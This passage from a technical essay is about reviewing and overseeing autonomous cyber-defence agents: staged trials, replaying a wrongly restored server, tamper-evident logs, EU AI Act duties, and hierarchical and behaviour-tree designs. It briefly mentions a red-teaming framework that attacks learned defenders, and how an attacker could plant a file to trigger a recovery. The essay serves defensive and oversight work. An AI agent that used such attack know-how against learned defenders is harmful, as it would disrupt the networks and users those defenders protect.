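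Inaction therefore came last, behind even random actions. One likely reason is that a reboot interrupts users only briefly, whereas a shutdown in the Swedish experiment lasted until the end of the episode. The relative weights on intrusion and disruption may also differ, but Du and Kiekintveld report only the totals. They tested the defender against the same two attackers it had trained on and did not compare it with human operators. They also saw it switch between isolating and rebooting machines while the attacker's identity was uncertain, but did not count how often.

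Training this way on a company's live network would be expensive. Eight copies of the network, each running eight-minute episodes for three days, can complete up to about 4,300 episodes, and the agent makes many mistakes in the early ones. Du and Kiekintveld leave the move to a production network for future work.

Defenders built on large language models need less training of this kind, but they also need to be tested without an attacker. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) ran 18 attacks on a small emulated network. The defenders contained 13 by blocking the attacker's address, and every block had the right target. In four of the other five runs, the software rejected a response because it lacked the required report, and in the fifth the model decided not to act. Even if the 13 blocks were independent, the true rate of wrong blocks could be as high as 21%. Every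 run included an attack, so the experiment cannot show how often the defenders would block legitimate traffic when there is no attack.

### A trial in four stages

An organisation can find this out on its own network by giving a defender more authority in stages. It should set a stopping rule for each stage before that stage begins, so that nobody is tempted to excuse a bad result.

| Stage | What the defender may do | When to stop |
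|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Record the action it would take | The recorded actions would have cost more than inaction, or one would have needlessly stopped a critical process |
| Recommend | Propose an action for a person to approve | Incidents cost more when analysts see the recommendation than when they do not |
| Act reversibly | Block one address or connection for a limited time | Needless blocks exceed a monthly cost limit, or a block does not end on time |
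| Act fully | Use Remove, Restore and shutdown on approved machines | It needlessly stops a critical process, or its incidents cost more than those people handle |

While the defender only observes, the team can work out what each action it proposes would have cost. If the invented wholesaler's defender proposes one needless Restore of the order server a month, at 17,000 euros each, those actions would cost 204,000 euros a year. A Restore that stops a real attack saves 63,000 euros after its own cost, so the defender would have to stop more than three real attacks a year to beat inaction. Real attacks may be too rare to test this, so the team should stage some and weight the results by how often it expects real attacks of that kind. It should also count repeated proposals for the same incident once, because an alert may persist when nobody acts on it.

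During the recommendation stage, the team can randomly select half of the incidents and hide the defender's proposal until the analyst has chosen a response. The team can then compare the defender with people under normal working conditions, and will soon have far more than five results. This also helps the team detect analysts who have begun to approve proposals out of habit.

For reversible actions, *PocketAgents* offers a useful model. The software carries out an action only if it is on an approved list and the defender submits a complete report. It then records the outcome. In one run, a single outside address received both legitimate monitoring data and the attacker's traffic, on different ports. The defender blocked only the attacker's port, so monitoring continued. Barbieri and colleagues note that their system does not yet support blocks that expire automatically, which an organisation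 would need at this stage. The team should also check that each command really ran, and limit how many blocks can be in force at once. Lifting a block may not recover the orders lost while it was in force.

The defender should first get full authority over machines whose loss for an hour would do little harm. The team can first try each new action on an emulated copy of the network and replay an attack against it, as *COHORT* does. Under the rule of three, showing that the serious error rate is below 1% takes about 300 actions without a serious error, or about seven months at ten actions a week. If the team retrains the defender or makes major changes to the network or the alert rules, the earlier results no longer apply, and the defender should go back to observing.

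## Reconstructing a wrong decision after an incident

Sooner or later, a defender that has authority to act will probably wipe a healthy machine. The organisation then needs a post-incident review to find out what the defender did, why, and what it cost. The review has six steps:

1. Preserve the evidence: the alerts, the defender's own record, the exact software it was running, and any copies of the machine's disk and memory. Do this before anyone updates or retrains the defender.
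2. Build the timeline, with alerts, decisions, commands and their effects on one clock.
3. Establish the true state of the machine at the moment of the decision.
4. Locate the fault.
5. Estimate the excess cost compared with the least disruptive response that would have worked.
6. Decide the correction and test it on the recorded case.

The first three steps are ordinary incident response. The current US government guide is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (NIST Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It advises investigators to work out the sequence of events, the machines involved in each and the underlying causes. They should also preserve their data so that they can show where it came from and that nobody has altered it. A chain of custody, the formal record of everyone who handled each item, may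 be unnecessary when no prosecution is likely, but the data still counts as evidence. The guide no longer explains how to carry out each task, because the details change too often, so an organisation has to write its own procedure for reviewing a defender.

Preserving evidence can delay recovery. At the invented wholesaler, each hour staff spend copying the order server's disk before restoring it adds 8,000 euros to the cost of the outage. Automatic disk copies at regular intervals would avoid most of that delay, though they don't capture memory.

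The third step requires searching beyond the wiped machine. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can lead investigators to underestimate an incident and leave an intruder active elsewhere. If the wiped server was clean but sat next to a compromised one, it may have been the intruder's next target. In that case, the defender detected a real attack but misidentified the server as compromised.

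### Five places to look for the fault

A decision passes through several pieces of software before it reaches a machine, and more than one of them can be at fault.

| Place | Typical fault | Evidence that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitoring reports an attack that did not happen, or misses one that did | The alert conflicts with what investigators find on the machine |
| Policy | The defender chooses badly, given its evidence and the costs it trained on | A replay gives the same choice, but another action has a lower expected cost even under the training costs |
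| Translation | Software turns the choice into the wrong command or picks the wrong machine | The choice and the command differ |
| Delivery | The command arrives late, twice or not at all | The command and the machine's own log differ |
| Cost function | The training penalties misstate the organisation's losses | The action is the best one under the training costs but not under the real ones |

The faulty McAfee signature of 2010 was an alert fault. Many policies output only a number, which separate code looks up in a list of actions, so a translation fault could occur if someone adds a machine and the list shifts by one place. The number that used to mean "restore the laptop" may then mean "restore the database". Even correct translation can mislead a reviewer. KEEP's policy returns no action while an agent is busy, and its translation code turns this into Monitor, so a reviewer who sees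 only a log of commands would probably think the policy had chosen to monitor.

Delivery can also fail on real software. In the Swedish experiment, full queues stopped some shutdown commands from running. A late command can do more damage than a lost one. If a Restore waits in a queue for an hour, it may wipe a server that an analyst has already cleaned.

Separating a policy fault from a fault in the cost function is harder, because both lead the defender to choose a harmful action. The reviewer has to calculate the expected cost of each action twice, once with the training penalties and once with the organisation's real losses. A policy can also learn badly from sound penalties. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's training program credits the rewards from a long action to the agent's next decision, so if users cannot work during a five-step Restore, the penalties count against whatever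 the agent does afterwards. Nobody has measured how much this alone changes KEEP's behaviour.

### What to record for each decision

A reviewer can separate these faults only if the defender's software saved enough at the time.

| Field | What to save |
|---|---|
| Observation | The exact input to the policy and the raw alerts behind it |
| Memory | Everything carried over from earlier steps, such as a list of flagged machines |
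| Action probabilities | The probability or score of every available action |
| Chosen action | The policy's choice and the random draw that selected it |
| Executed action | The command, its target, the machine's reply and what actually ran |
| Delay | The times of the observation, decision, command, start and finish |
| Model version | A digest of the policy file |
| Random seed | The seed and current state of every random-number generator |
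| Configuration | Software versions, the list of machines, permissions and cost settings |
| Later ground truth | What investigators found, how, when and with what confidence |

A digest is a short value calculated from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file changes the digest, so it identifies a file more reliably than a version name does. The paper on Trident, a system for attacking learned defenders, describes how its developers retrained KEEP. Rice and colleagues found that the policy file in Trident's repository records a larger network and different training settings than the paper describes, and nothing in the repository shows whether that file produced the published results. For H-MARL Expert, they confirmed by comparing digests that Trident's copy matched the original exactly.

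The configuration also has to include software that the developers did not list. To run the two CAGE 4 defenders, Rice and colleagues had to pin the versions of two undeclared software libraries.

Digests can also protect the record from alteration. Each new entry includes the digest of the previous one:

dₙ = H(entryₙ, dₙ₋₁)

Here H is the function that calculates a digest. If someone changes entry 50, its digest no longer matches the one in entry 51. An intruder could recalculate every later digest, so the organisation should regularly copy the latest one to a separate system. The defender should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Investigators should add their findings as new entries too, so a later correction does not hide what they first believed.

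The record also has to be kept on another machine, because a Restore may erase the logs of the machine it resets. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring logs to a few log servers. Storage need not be a problem. A defender that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, and at 10 kilobytes each the record would grow by about 10.5 gigabytes a year, not counting disk copies.

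### The gaps in CAGE 4's log

The log from TTCP's evaluation script for CAGE 4 would not be enough to reconstruct a wrong decision. The script saves the agents' observations and executed actions at each step and the total score for each episode, but not the true state, the reward at each step or the mission phase. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the log whether a Restore hit an intruder or how many points it lost. CybORG has a function that should divide the reward among machines, but Rice and colleagues found that it stops with an error. KEEP's copy of the evaluation script saves no log when run from the command line.

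The log also incorrectly records orders that the simulator discards. If a busy defender orders a Restore, the log shows Sleep, which does nothing. The reviewer sees an idle defender and cannot explain the lost point. A record of orders alone would be just as misleading, because it would show a Restore that never happened.

The simulator discards orders sent to busy agents, which affected the researchers' own comparison of two scripted defenders, one with decoys and one without. A supervisor sent Restore orders to both. The defender with decoys scored 244 points worse, which suggested that decoys were harmful, but its agents were busy more often, so more of their orders were discarded. This defender proposed about 773 decoys per episode and placed only 204, but its code marked the rest as done too. When the supervisor and both defenders waited for agents to become free, the gap shrank to 41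 points.

Written reasons do not solve the problem. Rice and colleagues cite an experiment by Castro and colleagues in which a language model defended the CAGE 4 network and gave a reason for each action. In 101 of 499 cases from one episode, the typical reason was that a decoy was still in progress, but the model ordered an Analyse action. A reviewer could therefore read a sensible reason for an action that never ran.

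Matching orders with executed actions after an incident requires care. An order at step t for an action that lasts d steps should appear as complete at step t + d − 1, so a five-step Restore ordered at step 10 appears as complete at step 14. Rice and colleagues first allowed a wider range of steps and wrongly matched some orders with the agents' own later actions. This overstated the share of orders carried out by four percentage points for KEEP and five for H-MARL Expert. On a working network, giving each command a unique number and recording it in the target machine's log would remove the need to infer matches from timing.

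They recommend that the evaluation script save the executed action, reward and true state at every step, so that outsiders can judge individual decisions. They also want the simulator to return an error when it rejects an order to a busy agent. Vyas and colleagues have a broader requirement, that a defender justify its decisions, but nobody can check a justification without the same kind of record.

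### Whether European law requires a log

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, which includes safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

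Most tools used only for cybersecurity probably fall outside the duties. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, applies this to a tool that monitors an energy network for intrusions. But that tool only alerts staff and operates independently of the grid's control systems, so the example does not settle whether the duties apply to a defence agent that can disconnect a grid controller on its own.

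The 2026 regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A cyber-defence agent sold only to stop intruders would probably not qualify, even if its mistakes could halt a power station. It could qualify if the provider also markets it as protection against dangerous machine movements.

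McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that a cybersecurity tool could still be high-risk by another route. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need an independent conformity assessment. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* reported that the Commission expected to treat AI cybersecurity components in connected devices as high-risk, but that report appears to predate the narrower definition. An organisation that wants to review its defence agent's decisions should therefore keep the full record whether or not the law requires one.

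### Replaying a wrongly restored server

Suppose the wholesaler's defender wipes the order server on a Tuesday morning. The details are invented.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | An administrator's update tool runs a command on the server, and monitoring raises alert A, "remote command" |
| 10:14 | A late backup reads thousands of files, and monitoring raises alert B, "possible ransomware" |
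| 10:15 | The policy gives Restore a probability of 62%, Analyse 21%, waiting 9% and Remove 8%, and the random draw selects Restore |
| 10:16 | The server begins the Restore |
| 12:16 | Customers can order again |

An automatic disk copy from 10:10 contains no sign of an intruder. The logs of the update tool and the backup program account for both alerts. The Restore erased the server's memory, so the investigators cannot rule out a malicious program that ran only in memory. They put the chance of this at 5%. The command named the right server, and the server's log shows a single Restore that started a minute after the decision, so translation and delivery worked.

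The reviewer first replays the exact input by loading the saved policy file and giving it the recorded observation and memory. The policy produces the same four probabilities. Restore covers the range from 0 to 0.62 and the recorded random draw was 0.37, so the replay selects Restore again. If the probabilities had differed, the record would have been incomplete or wrong, and further replays would have been unreliable.

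Next the reviewer removes B, the false ransomware alert. Deleting it from the observation lowers the probability of Restore only from 62% to 58%, because the defender's memory still lists the server as flagged. Deleting it from the memory as well lowers the probability to 6%. If the reviewer instead keeps B and removes A from both places, the probability is 49%. B therefore influenced the decision much more than A did.

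The false alert explains why the defender acted, but false alerts are common, and a defender should allow for them. In the wholesaler's records, 12% of similar pairs of alerts came from real attacks. With the costs used earlier, the expected gain from the Restore was 0.12 × 80,000 − 17,000, or −7,400 euros, so it was a bad decision even on the information available at the time.

In training, a Restore lost the agent 1 point on any machine and a missed compromise lost it 20, so a Restore was worthwhile whenever the chance of a compromise exceeded 5%. The chance here was 12%, so the policy did what its training had rewarded. On the order server, however, a missed compromise does only about 4.7 times as much harm as a Restore. The reviewer concludes that the alert and the cost function were both at fault.

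### Policies that use chance or memory

Replay is simplest for a policy that always gives the same action for the same observation. If the policy draws actions at random, the reviewer needs the recorded draw to establish what the defender did, and the action probabilities to establish what it would usually do. The wholesaler's defender would have chosen something other than Restore in 38% of draws, so a reviewer who made a single new draw might wrongly conclude that the fault had disappeared.

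KEEP's score changes from run to run because its choices depend on random numbers. When Rice and colleagues fixed those numbers, two machines with different processors gave the same result to the last printed digit. Exact replay is therefore possible for at least some neural defenders. It can require several seeds, because a program may take random numbers from more than one library. The researchers' test software for H-MARL Expert resets three random number generators, while their software for KEEP resets one.

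The defender's memory makes replay harder because its contents depend on earlier observations. The safest way to remove alert B is to start the replay before 10:14 and feed in the recorded observations without it, so that the defender builds its memory as if the alert had never occurred. This works only while the defender keeps choosing the actions in the record. If it chooses Analyse at 10:15 instead, the recording doesn't contain the observation that would follow, so the reviewer needs a simulator from then on.

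If a defender keeps learning in service, the policy that made a wrong decision may no longer exist when the decision is reviewed. The organisation would have to save a copy of the policy after every update. If the defender relies on a language model that another company hosts, the organisation may not be able to save the model at all.

### Estimating the excess cost

To measure the harm the Restore did, the reviewer runs pairs of simulations, one with the Restore and one without it, both starting at 10:15 with a clean server. The reviewer has to block Restore on that server throughout the run without it. Otherwise, if its input stayed the same, the defender would have a 62% chance of choosing Restore again at the next step.

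Both runs use the same random numbers for customers' orders and equipment faults, so a morning that is busy in one run is also busy in the other. Each source of chance needs its own sequence of random numbers, because if the sources share a sequence, one extra draw in one run changes every later event. In the tests by Rice and colleagues, paired runs shared KEEP's random draws only until the supervisor's first order changed the episode. Pairing narrowed their intervals only modestly, because differences between scenarios made up a small part of the variation.

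Suppose 200 pairs give a mean difference of 18,600 euros with a standard deviation of 6,400. The 95% interval is

18,600 ± 1.96 × 6,400 ÷ √200 = 18,600 ± 887

or about 17,700 to 19,500 euros. The estimate is higher than the planned 17,000 because in some runs the warehouse program fails to reconnect after the Restore and someone has to restart it. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many pairs.

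The reviewer should also compare two sets of runs without the Restore, using different random numbers for each, to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Rice and colleagues did this with KEEP. In the most uneven comparison of two identical policies, one scored higher in 66 of 100 episodes, a difference that would have been significant in an ordinary statistical test.

The interval covers only random variation inside the simulator. The reviewer can compare the simulated outages with the real one, which lasted two hours, but nobody can observe what would have happened on the real network without the Restore. Suppose the simulator treats every order missed during the outage as lost, but customers who account for half of the 16,000-euro loss come back and order in the afternoon. The excess cost is then 10,600 euros, far outside the interval. More simulations would not reveal this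 error, but the company's sales records might.

The simulation also cannot show whether an intruder was in the server's memory. If the investigators' 5% estimate is right, and removing a real intruder averts 80,000 euros of damage, the expected excess cost falls by 4,000 euros, from 18,600 to 14,600. The reviewer should report this figure alongside the one for a clean server.

### Deciding the correction

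The wholesaler needs to improve the alert rule so that it recognises scheduled backups, and to retrain the defender with a separate penalty for each machine. Retraining with the same penalties would probably produce another defender that restores the order server too readily. Until both changes are made, the company can require a person to approve any Restore of the order server. Nelson and colleagues recommend letting staff choose containment actions by hand, even when automated measures are available, and sharing lessons as soon as they emerge instead of waiting for recovery to finish.

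Before the new version goes into service, the team should replay Tuesday's input and check the probability of Restore directly. It should also replay recordings of real attacks, including one in which an intruder uses the backup program to copy files. If the new alert rule ignores everything that program does, it will prevent another false alarm like Tuesday's but also hide that intruder.

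## What a hierarchical agent shows a reviewer

In the wholesaler's review, a single neural network mapped the observation to the decision to wipe the server. A hierarchical agent adds an intermediate decision to the record. A controller chooses among sub-policies, such as one for investigating and one for recovering machines, and the chosen sub-policy picks actions until control returns to the controller. If the defender wipes a healthy server, a reviewer can check whether the controller was wrong to start recovering machines or the recovery sub-policy picked the wrong machine.

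### Options

Researchers usually describe a sub-policy of this kind as an option, which has three parts:

- I, the set of situations in which it may start
- π, the policy that picks actions while it runs
- β, the probability that it stops in each situation it reaches.

The wholesaler could define a Recover option that may start only when a machine has an unresolved alert. While running, Recover chooses Remove or Restore and a target. It stops when no alerts are left or after 20 steps, whichever comes first. The start condition, the choice of action and target, and the stop condition can use only the defender's observations and memory. If the log shows that Recover started without an unresolved alert, the reviewer has found a software fault without interpreting a neural network.

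During training, the controller learns the value of an option from everything that happens while it runs and afterwards:

Q(s, ω) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)]

Here s is the situation in which option ω starts, k is the number of steps it runs, s′ is the situation when it stops, and V is the return expected from there. E is the average over all random outcomes. Suppose Recover loses 1 point for a Restore on its first step and 10 on its third because a user cannot work. With γ at 0.99, these losses lower the value of choosing Recover by 1 + 0.99² × 10, or about 10.8 points. They count against the controller's choice even if the only mistake was the sub-policy's choice of machine.

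*Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Godin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar structure. In CAGE 4, its upper policy chooses between investigation, traffic control and recovery. Its lower policy then picks the action based on that choice and the defender's current estimate of the network's state. In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, the upper level instead chooses which component to recover, and the lower level chooses how. Restoring the wrong server would be an upper-level error in that system, but a lower-level error in one where the lower policy picks the target. A reviewer therefore has to know what each level decides before using the log to locate a fault.

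### A sub-policy for each attacker

*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024; first presented in 2022) describes the defender that won the first CAGE Challenge. Foley and Highnam trained one sub-policy against B-line, an attacker that is given the network's layout, and another against Meander, an attacker that has to explore. They then trained a controller to choose between the sub-policies, in episodes where either attacker might appear. The controller chooses again at every step, so each choice lasts for only one action.

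| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line sub-policy alone | −10.80 | −61.05 | −35.93 |
| Meander sub-policy alone | −38.52 | −7.06 | −22.79 |
| Learned controller | −11.01 | −5.84 | −8.43 |
| Controller told who the attacker is | −10.70 | −6.12 | −8.41 |
| Random choice at each step | −41.68 | −33.52 | −37.60 |

The learned controller did as well as one that was always given the attacker's identity. Against Meander it scored slightly better, perhaps by chance or because a mixture of the two sub-policies works better than the specialist alone. If the mixture is better, a log entry showing the "wrong" sub-policy is not evidence of a mistake.

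The follow-up paper, *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022), shows this problem more clearly. It reports how often a controller of the same kind picked the sub-policy that matched the attacker in CAGE 2. Over 100 steps, the controller did so 30.3% of the time against B-line and 42.9% against Meander, both below the 50% expected from random choice. Yet with improved sub-policies, this controller scored −13.14 against B-line and −21.21 against Meander, while one that always identified the attacker scored −13.00 and −17.56. Apparently, most of the mismatched choices came when they did little harm. A reviewer who read each choice as a guess about the attacker would have found errors on most steps, few of which affected the result.

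Foley and colleagues replaced this controller with two simpler ones, each of which decides once, at step 4, and keeps the same sub-policy for the rest of the episode. One is a written rule that identifies the attacker as Meander if it has scanned two different machines by then. The other is a bandit, a simple learner that keeps an average reward for each possible choice after each sequence of four observations it has encountered. It receives 1 point for identifying the attacker correctly and −1 for a mistake, so an average of 0.9 means the choice was right 95% of the time after that sequence. A reviewer can look up this average and the number of cases used to calculate it, which is impossible with a neural controller.

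Both identified the attacker in all 1,000 test episodes, but they only had to distinguish two scripted attackers whose opening moves differ. A new attacker that scanned two machines and then headed straight for the operational server would look like Meander. The damage might come at step 60, long after the decision that caused it.

The two possible mistakes are also very unequal. Using the Meander sub-policy against B-line loses about 12 points more than using the B-line specialist, while using the better of the two B-line sub-policies against Meander loses about 252 points more than using the Meander sub-policy. The B-line sub-policy is therefore the better choice only when the probability of B-line exceeds 252 ÷ (252 + 12), or about 95%. A controller that gives B-line a 90% probability should still pick the Meander sub-policy, so the log needs to record the probability as well as the choice.

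In an ablation study, Foley and colleagues also hid one kind of information at a time to see which kinds the sub-policies depend on. When they hid the attacker's level of access to each machine, the Meander sub-policy's average score fell from about −18 to −781. A score of −781 is a loss of almost 8 points per step, which is only possible if the attacker repeatedly disrupts the operational server. Hiding which machines the attacker had scanned reduced the average only to −45. For the two B-line sub-policies, hiding whether the last action had worked made the losses two to three times as large.

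SHAP, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs, gave the same order of importance: access first, then scans, then the last action. These rankings are useful for checking that a sub-policy relies on sensible evidence. But hiding information also gives the network inputs unlike those it trained on, which may account for part of the fall to −781. Importance averaged over many decisions also cannot explain why a sub-policy restored a particular server at a particular time.

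### A sub-policy for each task

H-MARL, the CAGE 4 defender by Singh and colleagues, has sub-policies for tasks instead of attackers. One investigates machines and another recovers them. In the Expert version, the controller is a fixed rule that chooses Recover if there are indicators of compromise and Investigate otherwise, so only the sub-policies are learned. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), which used H-MARL Expert as its test defender, also describes each of the five agents as switching from investigation to recovery when it detects malicious files on a machine.

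Expert, whose controller a reviewer can read, beat Meta, the version with a trained controller, by 52 points. A reviewer can check Expert's decision by looking for the indicator in the record. But an attacker who learned the rule could plant a detectable file on an important machine to trigger a recovery there.

The controller can also apply the rule correctly but act on a false alert. H-MARL keeps a list of flagged machines like the one Rice and colleagues reconstructed for KEEP, on which fewer than 30% of the machines were compromised. If H-MARL's list is as unreliable, its controller will often choose Recover for a healthy machine while following the rule as designed, and the fault will lie in the alert or the rule.

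It can be harder to tell whether a learned controller is at fault, because Singh and colleagues found that weak sub-policies bias it. Suppose the wholesaler's controller estimates a 25% chance that the order server is compromised. Restoring the server at once has an expected gain of 0.25 × 80,000 − 17,000, or 3,000 euros. If an investigation always found the intruder but allowed 10,000 euros of extra damage, investigating first would gain 0.25 × (80,000 − 10,000 − 17,000), or 13,250 euros. If the Investigate sub-policy found only one intruder in ten, that gain would fall to 1,325 euros, and the controller would be right to choose Recover. A reviewer would see in the log that the controller keeps wiping servers without checking them, but the team would need to repair the Investigate sub-policy.

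### A chain of command

Qu, He and colleagues (2026), in *HC-MARL*, add more levels. Their three-level version has an overall commander, three regional commanders and seven agents that act on the network. A commander does not pick a sub-policy. It sends each subordinate eight numbers, which set priorities for different types of action. The subordinate's neural network gives a weight to each of 82 actions, and the software multiplies those weights by the priorities. It then adds the result to a second set of weights, a mask based on expert knowledge:

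score(a) = u × network(a) × priority(a) + v × mask(a)

Here a is an action, and u and v set the relative influence of the two parts. The mask favours an immediate Remove or Restore once an attacker has gained privileges on a machine.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the network gives Analyse 0.6 and Restore 0.4, the commander gives them priorities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the mask gives them 0 and 1. If u and v are both 0.5, Analyse scores 0.27 and Restore 0.60. Without the mask, Analyse would have scored higher, at 0.27 to 0.10. A reviewer can work out that the mask decided the outcome if the log contains all three sets of numbers, but not if it contains only the final scores.

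Rice and colleagues report that the mask improved HC-MARL's published score by 242 points. That is more than the total loss of most leading CAGE 4 defenders, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper reports more Restores than points lost, which is impossible under the standard scoring because each Restore loses a point. One possible explanation is that the score includes training bonuses, such as 0.2 points for a successful Analyse, decoy or Remove.

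Those bonuses could themselves cause wrong actions. The simulator can wrongly report that a Remove action succeeded, and if the training program accepted those reports, it would have rewarded useless Removes. A reviewer of a hierarchical agent therefore has to examine the rewards at each level as well as the total.

Information is also lost when subordinates report to their commander. Another neural network combines their messages and averages the result, so the commander receives a single list of 76 numbers whether it has two subordinates or seven. The commander, or a reviewer who has only the combined list, may be unable to tell which subordinate reported an intruder, so the log should contain the original messages.

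### Tracing one wrong Restore

Suppose the wholesaler installs a defender built like H-MARL Expert, and one afternoon it wipes the order server again. The details are invented.

| Stage | What the log shows | What investigators find |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A new malicious file on laptop 7, and an alert on the order server from the night before | An attacker on laptop 7 only |
| Controller | Indicators present, so Recover | Correct, because one machine needed recovery |
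| Recover sub-policy | Restore order server 55%, Restore laptop 7 30%, Remove on laptop 7 15% | Wrong machine |
| Command | Restore order server, 14:21 to 16:21 | Matches the choice |

The controller assessed the situation correctly, but the sub-policy chose the wrong target. If laptop 7 had also been clean, the controller would still have followed its rule, but on false evidence. If the log had shown no indicators, the controller's software would have broken the rule.

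Replaying the incident with one level changed at a time cannot confirm which level was at fault, because either change would have prevented almost the whole loss. The Restore cost 17,000 euros, and the attacker did another 3,000 euros of damage on laptop 7 in the meantime. If the controller's decision stays the same but the target is laptop 7, the loss is only the 150 euros it costs to restore a laptop. If the reviewer instead forces the controller to choose Investigate, the sub-policy analyses laptop 7 and the defender restores it a little later, for a total loss of 650 euros. To decide which level was at fault, the company needs a written description of each level's job. Here the controller's job was to decide whether any machine needed recovery, and it did that correctly.

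The log cannot show why the Recover sub-policy chose to restore the server. The reviewer can delete the old alert on the server and run the sub-policy again. If the probability of restoring the server falls from 55% to 10%, the choice depended on that alert, but the reviewer still would not know why it outweighed a new malicious file on a laptop. The network may have learned in training that servers matter more, or that old alerts usually mean a hidden attacker. The hierarchy does narrow the search to one sub-policy and two types of action.

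A hierarchical defender has to save more than a single-network defender to make such a trace possible. The log must include each level's input, the controller's choice and the probabilities behind it, the messages between levels, and when and why each sub-policy started and stopped. It must also include a digest of every policy file, of which the released version of H-MARL Expert has sixteen.

### Misleading labels, shared errors and delays

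The name of a sub-policy is a reliable guide to its actions only if the software restricts it to actions that match the name. If Recover can choose only Remove and Restore, a reviewer knows what kind of action to expect, but if it can also wait or place decoys, it may have learned to do so most of the time. Foley and Highnam's labels are an even weaker guide, because they identify the attacker used in training and not the actions the sub-policy prefers. A team can check the labels by counting each sub-policy's actions in a test and how often those actions target a compromised machine. It should repeat the count after retraining, especially if it trains the controller and sub-policies together, as in H-MARL Collective, because their roles can then shift.

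Agreement between levels often doesn't confirm a decision, because the levels may share the same error. Suppose the controller and the sub-policy each misjudge a healthy server one time in ten. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong one time in 100. If the same false alert misleads both, they could both be wrong one time in ten. Lee and colleagues give both levels the same estimate of the network's state, so an error in that estimate affects both. HC-MARL sends its alerts to agents throughout the hierarchy, so a single false alert could influence decisions in several parts of the network. The reviewer should trace each level's evidence back to the original alert before counting it as separate support.

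Long actions make it harder to connect a decision with its result. If the controller changes from Recover to Investigate during a five-step Restore, the change has no effect until the Restore ends. A log that lists only the current sub-policy would then list an outage under Investigate even though Recover caused it. Labelling each action with the number of the controller decision that started it would prevent this.

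### Whether reviewers do better

A log with several levels gives reviewers more places to look, which could speed them up or distract them. The evaluations of these designs measure scores, accuracy and the state of the network. None includes an experiment in which people diagnosed failures faster or more accurately with a hierarchical agent. Lee and colleagues came closest to involving potential reviewers, consulting a security operations manager, a senior analyst and two senior engineers about the design. Practitioners confirmed that the design was viable, but this does not show that it helps people diagnose failures.

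The experiment would require fairly few resources. A team could record incidents from one hierarchical defender and plant a fault in each, for example by replacing the controller's choice or changing the sub-policy's target. Half of the reviewers would receive the full log, and the other half the same log without the controller's entries. Because the defender and the incidents are identical, any difference in speed or accuracy would come from those entries. If they raised the share of correct diagnoses from 60% to 80%, about 80 independent reviews in each group would give the team an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

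## What a neurosymbolic agent shows a reviewer

In the wholesaler's second incident, the reviewer could follow the log only as far as the Recover sub-policy, which is a neural network. A neurosymbolic agent combines neural networks with parts that a person can read, such as written rules, a graph of permitted steps or a tree of conditions. After an incident, the readable parts can give the reviewer a trace of the conditions that led to an action. They can also prevent an incident if they include a rule that stops the agent from shutting down a listed critical process. A design may offer only one of these benefits.

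### One pass through a behaviour tree

Game developers and roboticists use behaviour trees to control characters and machines. Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees*, built a CAGE 2 defender around one. It has four types of node:

- A condition checks a fact, such as whether the current strategy still fits.
- An action does something, such as choosing a strategy or sending a command.
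- A sequence runs its children from left to right and succeeds only if all of them succeed.
- A fallback runs its children from left to right until one succeeds.

Conditions and actions are the leaves, at the ends of the branches. Each node returns "success", "failure" or "running", and its parent uses this result to decide what to run next. One pass from the root is a tick, and the defender runs one at every step:

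1. The root is a sequence. Its first child is a fallback that checks whether to keep the current strategy. If not, a neural network labels the attacker as B-line or Meander from the last five observations.
2. Another neural network, trained against that attacker, chooses an action. The researchers cut the simulator's 145 possible actions to 52.
3. Conditions check whether the choice is an analysis, a decoy or a mitigation (Remove or Restore), and only the matching branch runs.
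4. That branch sends the command to the simulator.

The order of the checks is explicit, but neural networks identify the attacker and select the response. A reviewer can see that the defender entered the mitigation branch, but not why it picked a particular server.

The nodes exchange information through a shared store, and each node can read only the values it needs. If a team saves those values at every tick, a reviewer can see what information each node had.

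### How the search found the tree

Potteiger and colleagues found the tree by genetic programming, which scores a population of candidate programs and creates the next generation by combining and altering the better ones. They started with 16 trees and a simple baseline tree, and ran 200 generations. To save time, they scored the trees in a simpler game, where a firefighter contains a fire on a random network of ten nodes. Drones reveal the fire, as monitoring reveals an attacker, and retardant blocks it, as Remove and Restore do. The score was

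fitness = a × V − b × L − c × B

Here V is the number of network nodes the firefighter can see, L is the number of nodes in the tree, and B is the number of burnt-out network nodes, summed over all steps. The weights a, b and c set the importance of each. The penalty on L favours trees short enough to read.

The best tree scored −19.45, the same as one an expert wrote by hand, so a team that can write its own tree would probably lose little by skipping the search. The formula also doesn't penalise putting retardant on a node the fire would never have reached, which is the game's equivalent of a needless Restore. Any restraint in the finished defender has to come from its neural networks, which were trained on the standard CAGE 2 reward.

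### Where the 39% gain comes from

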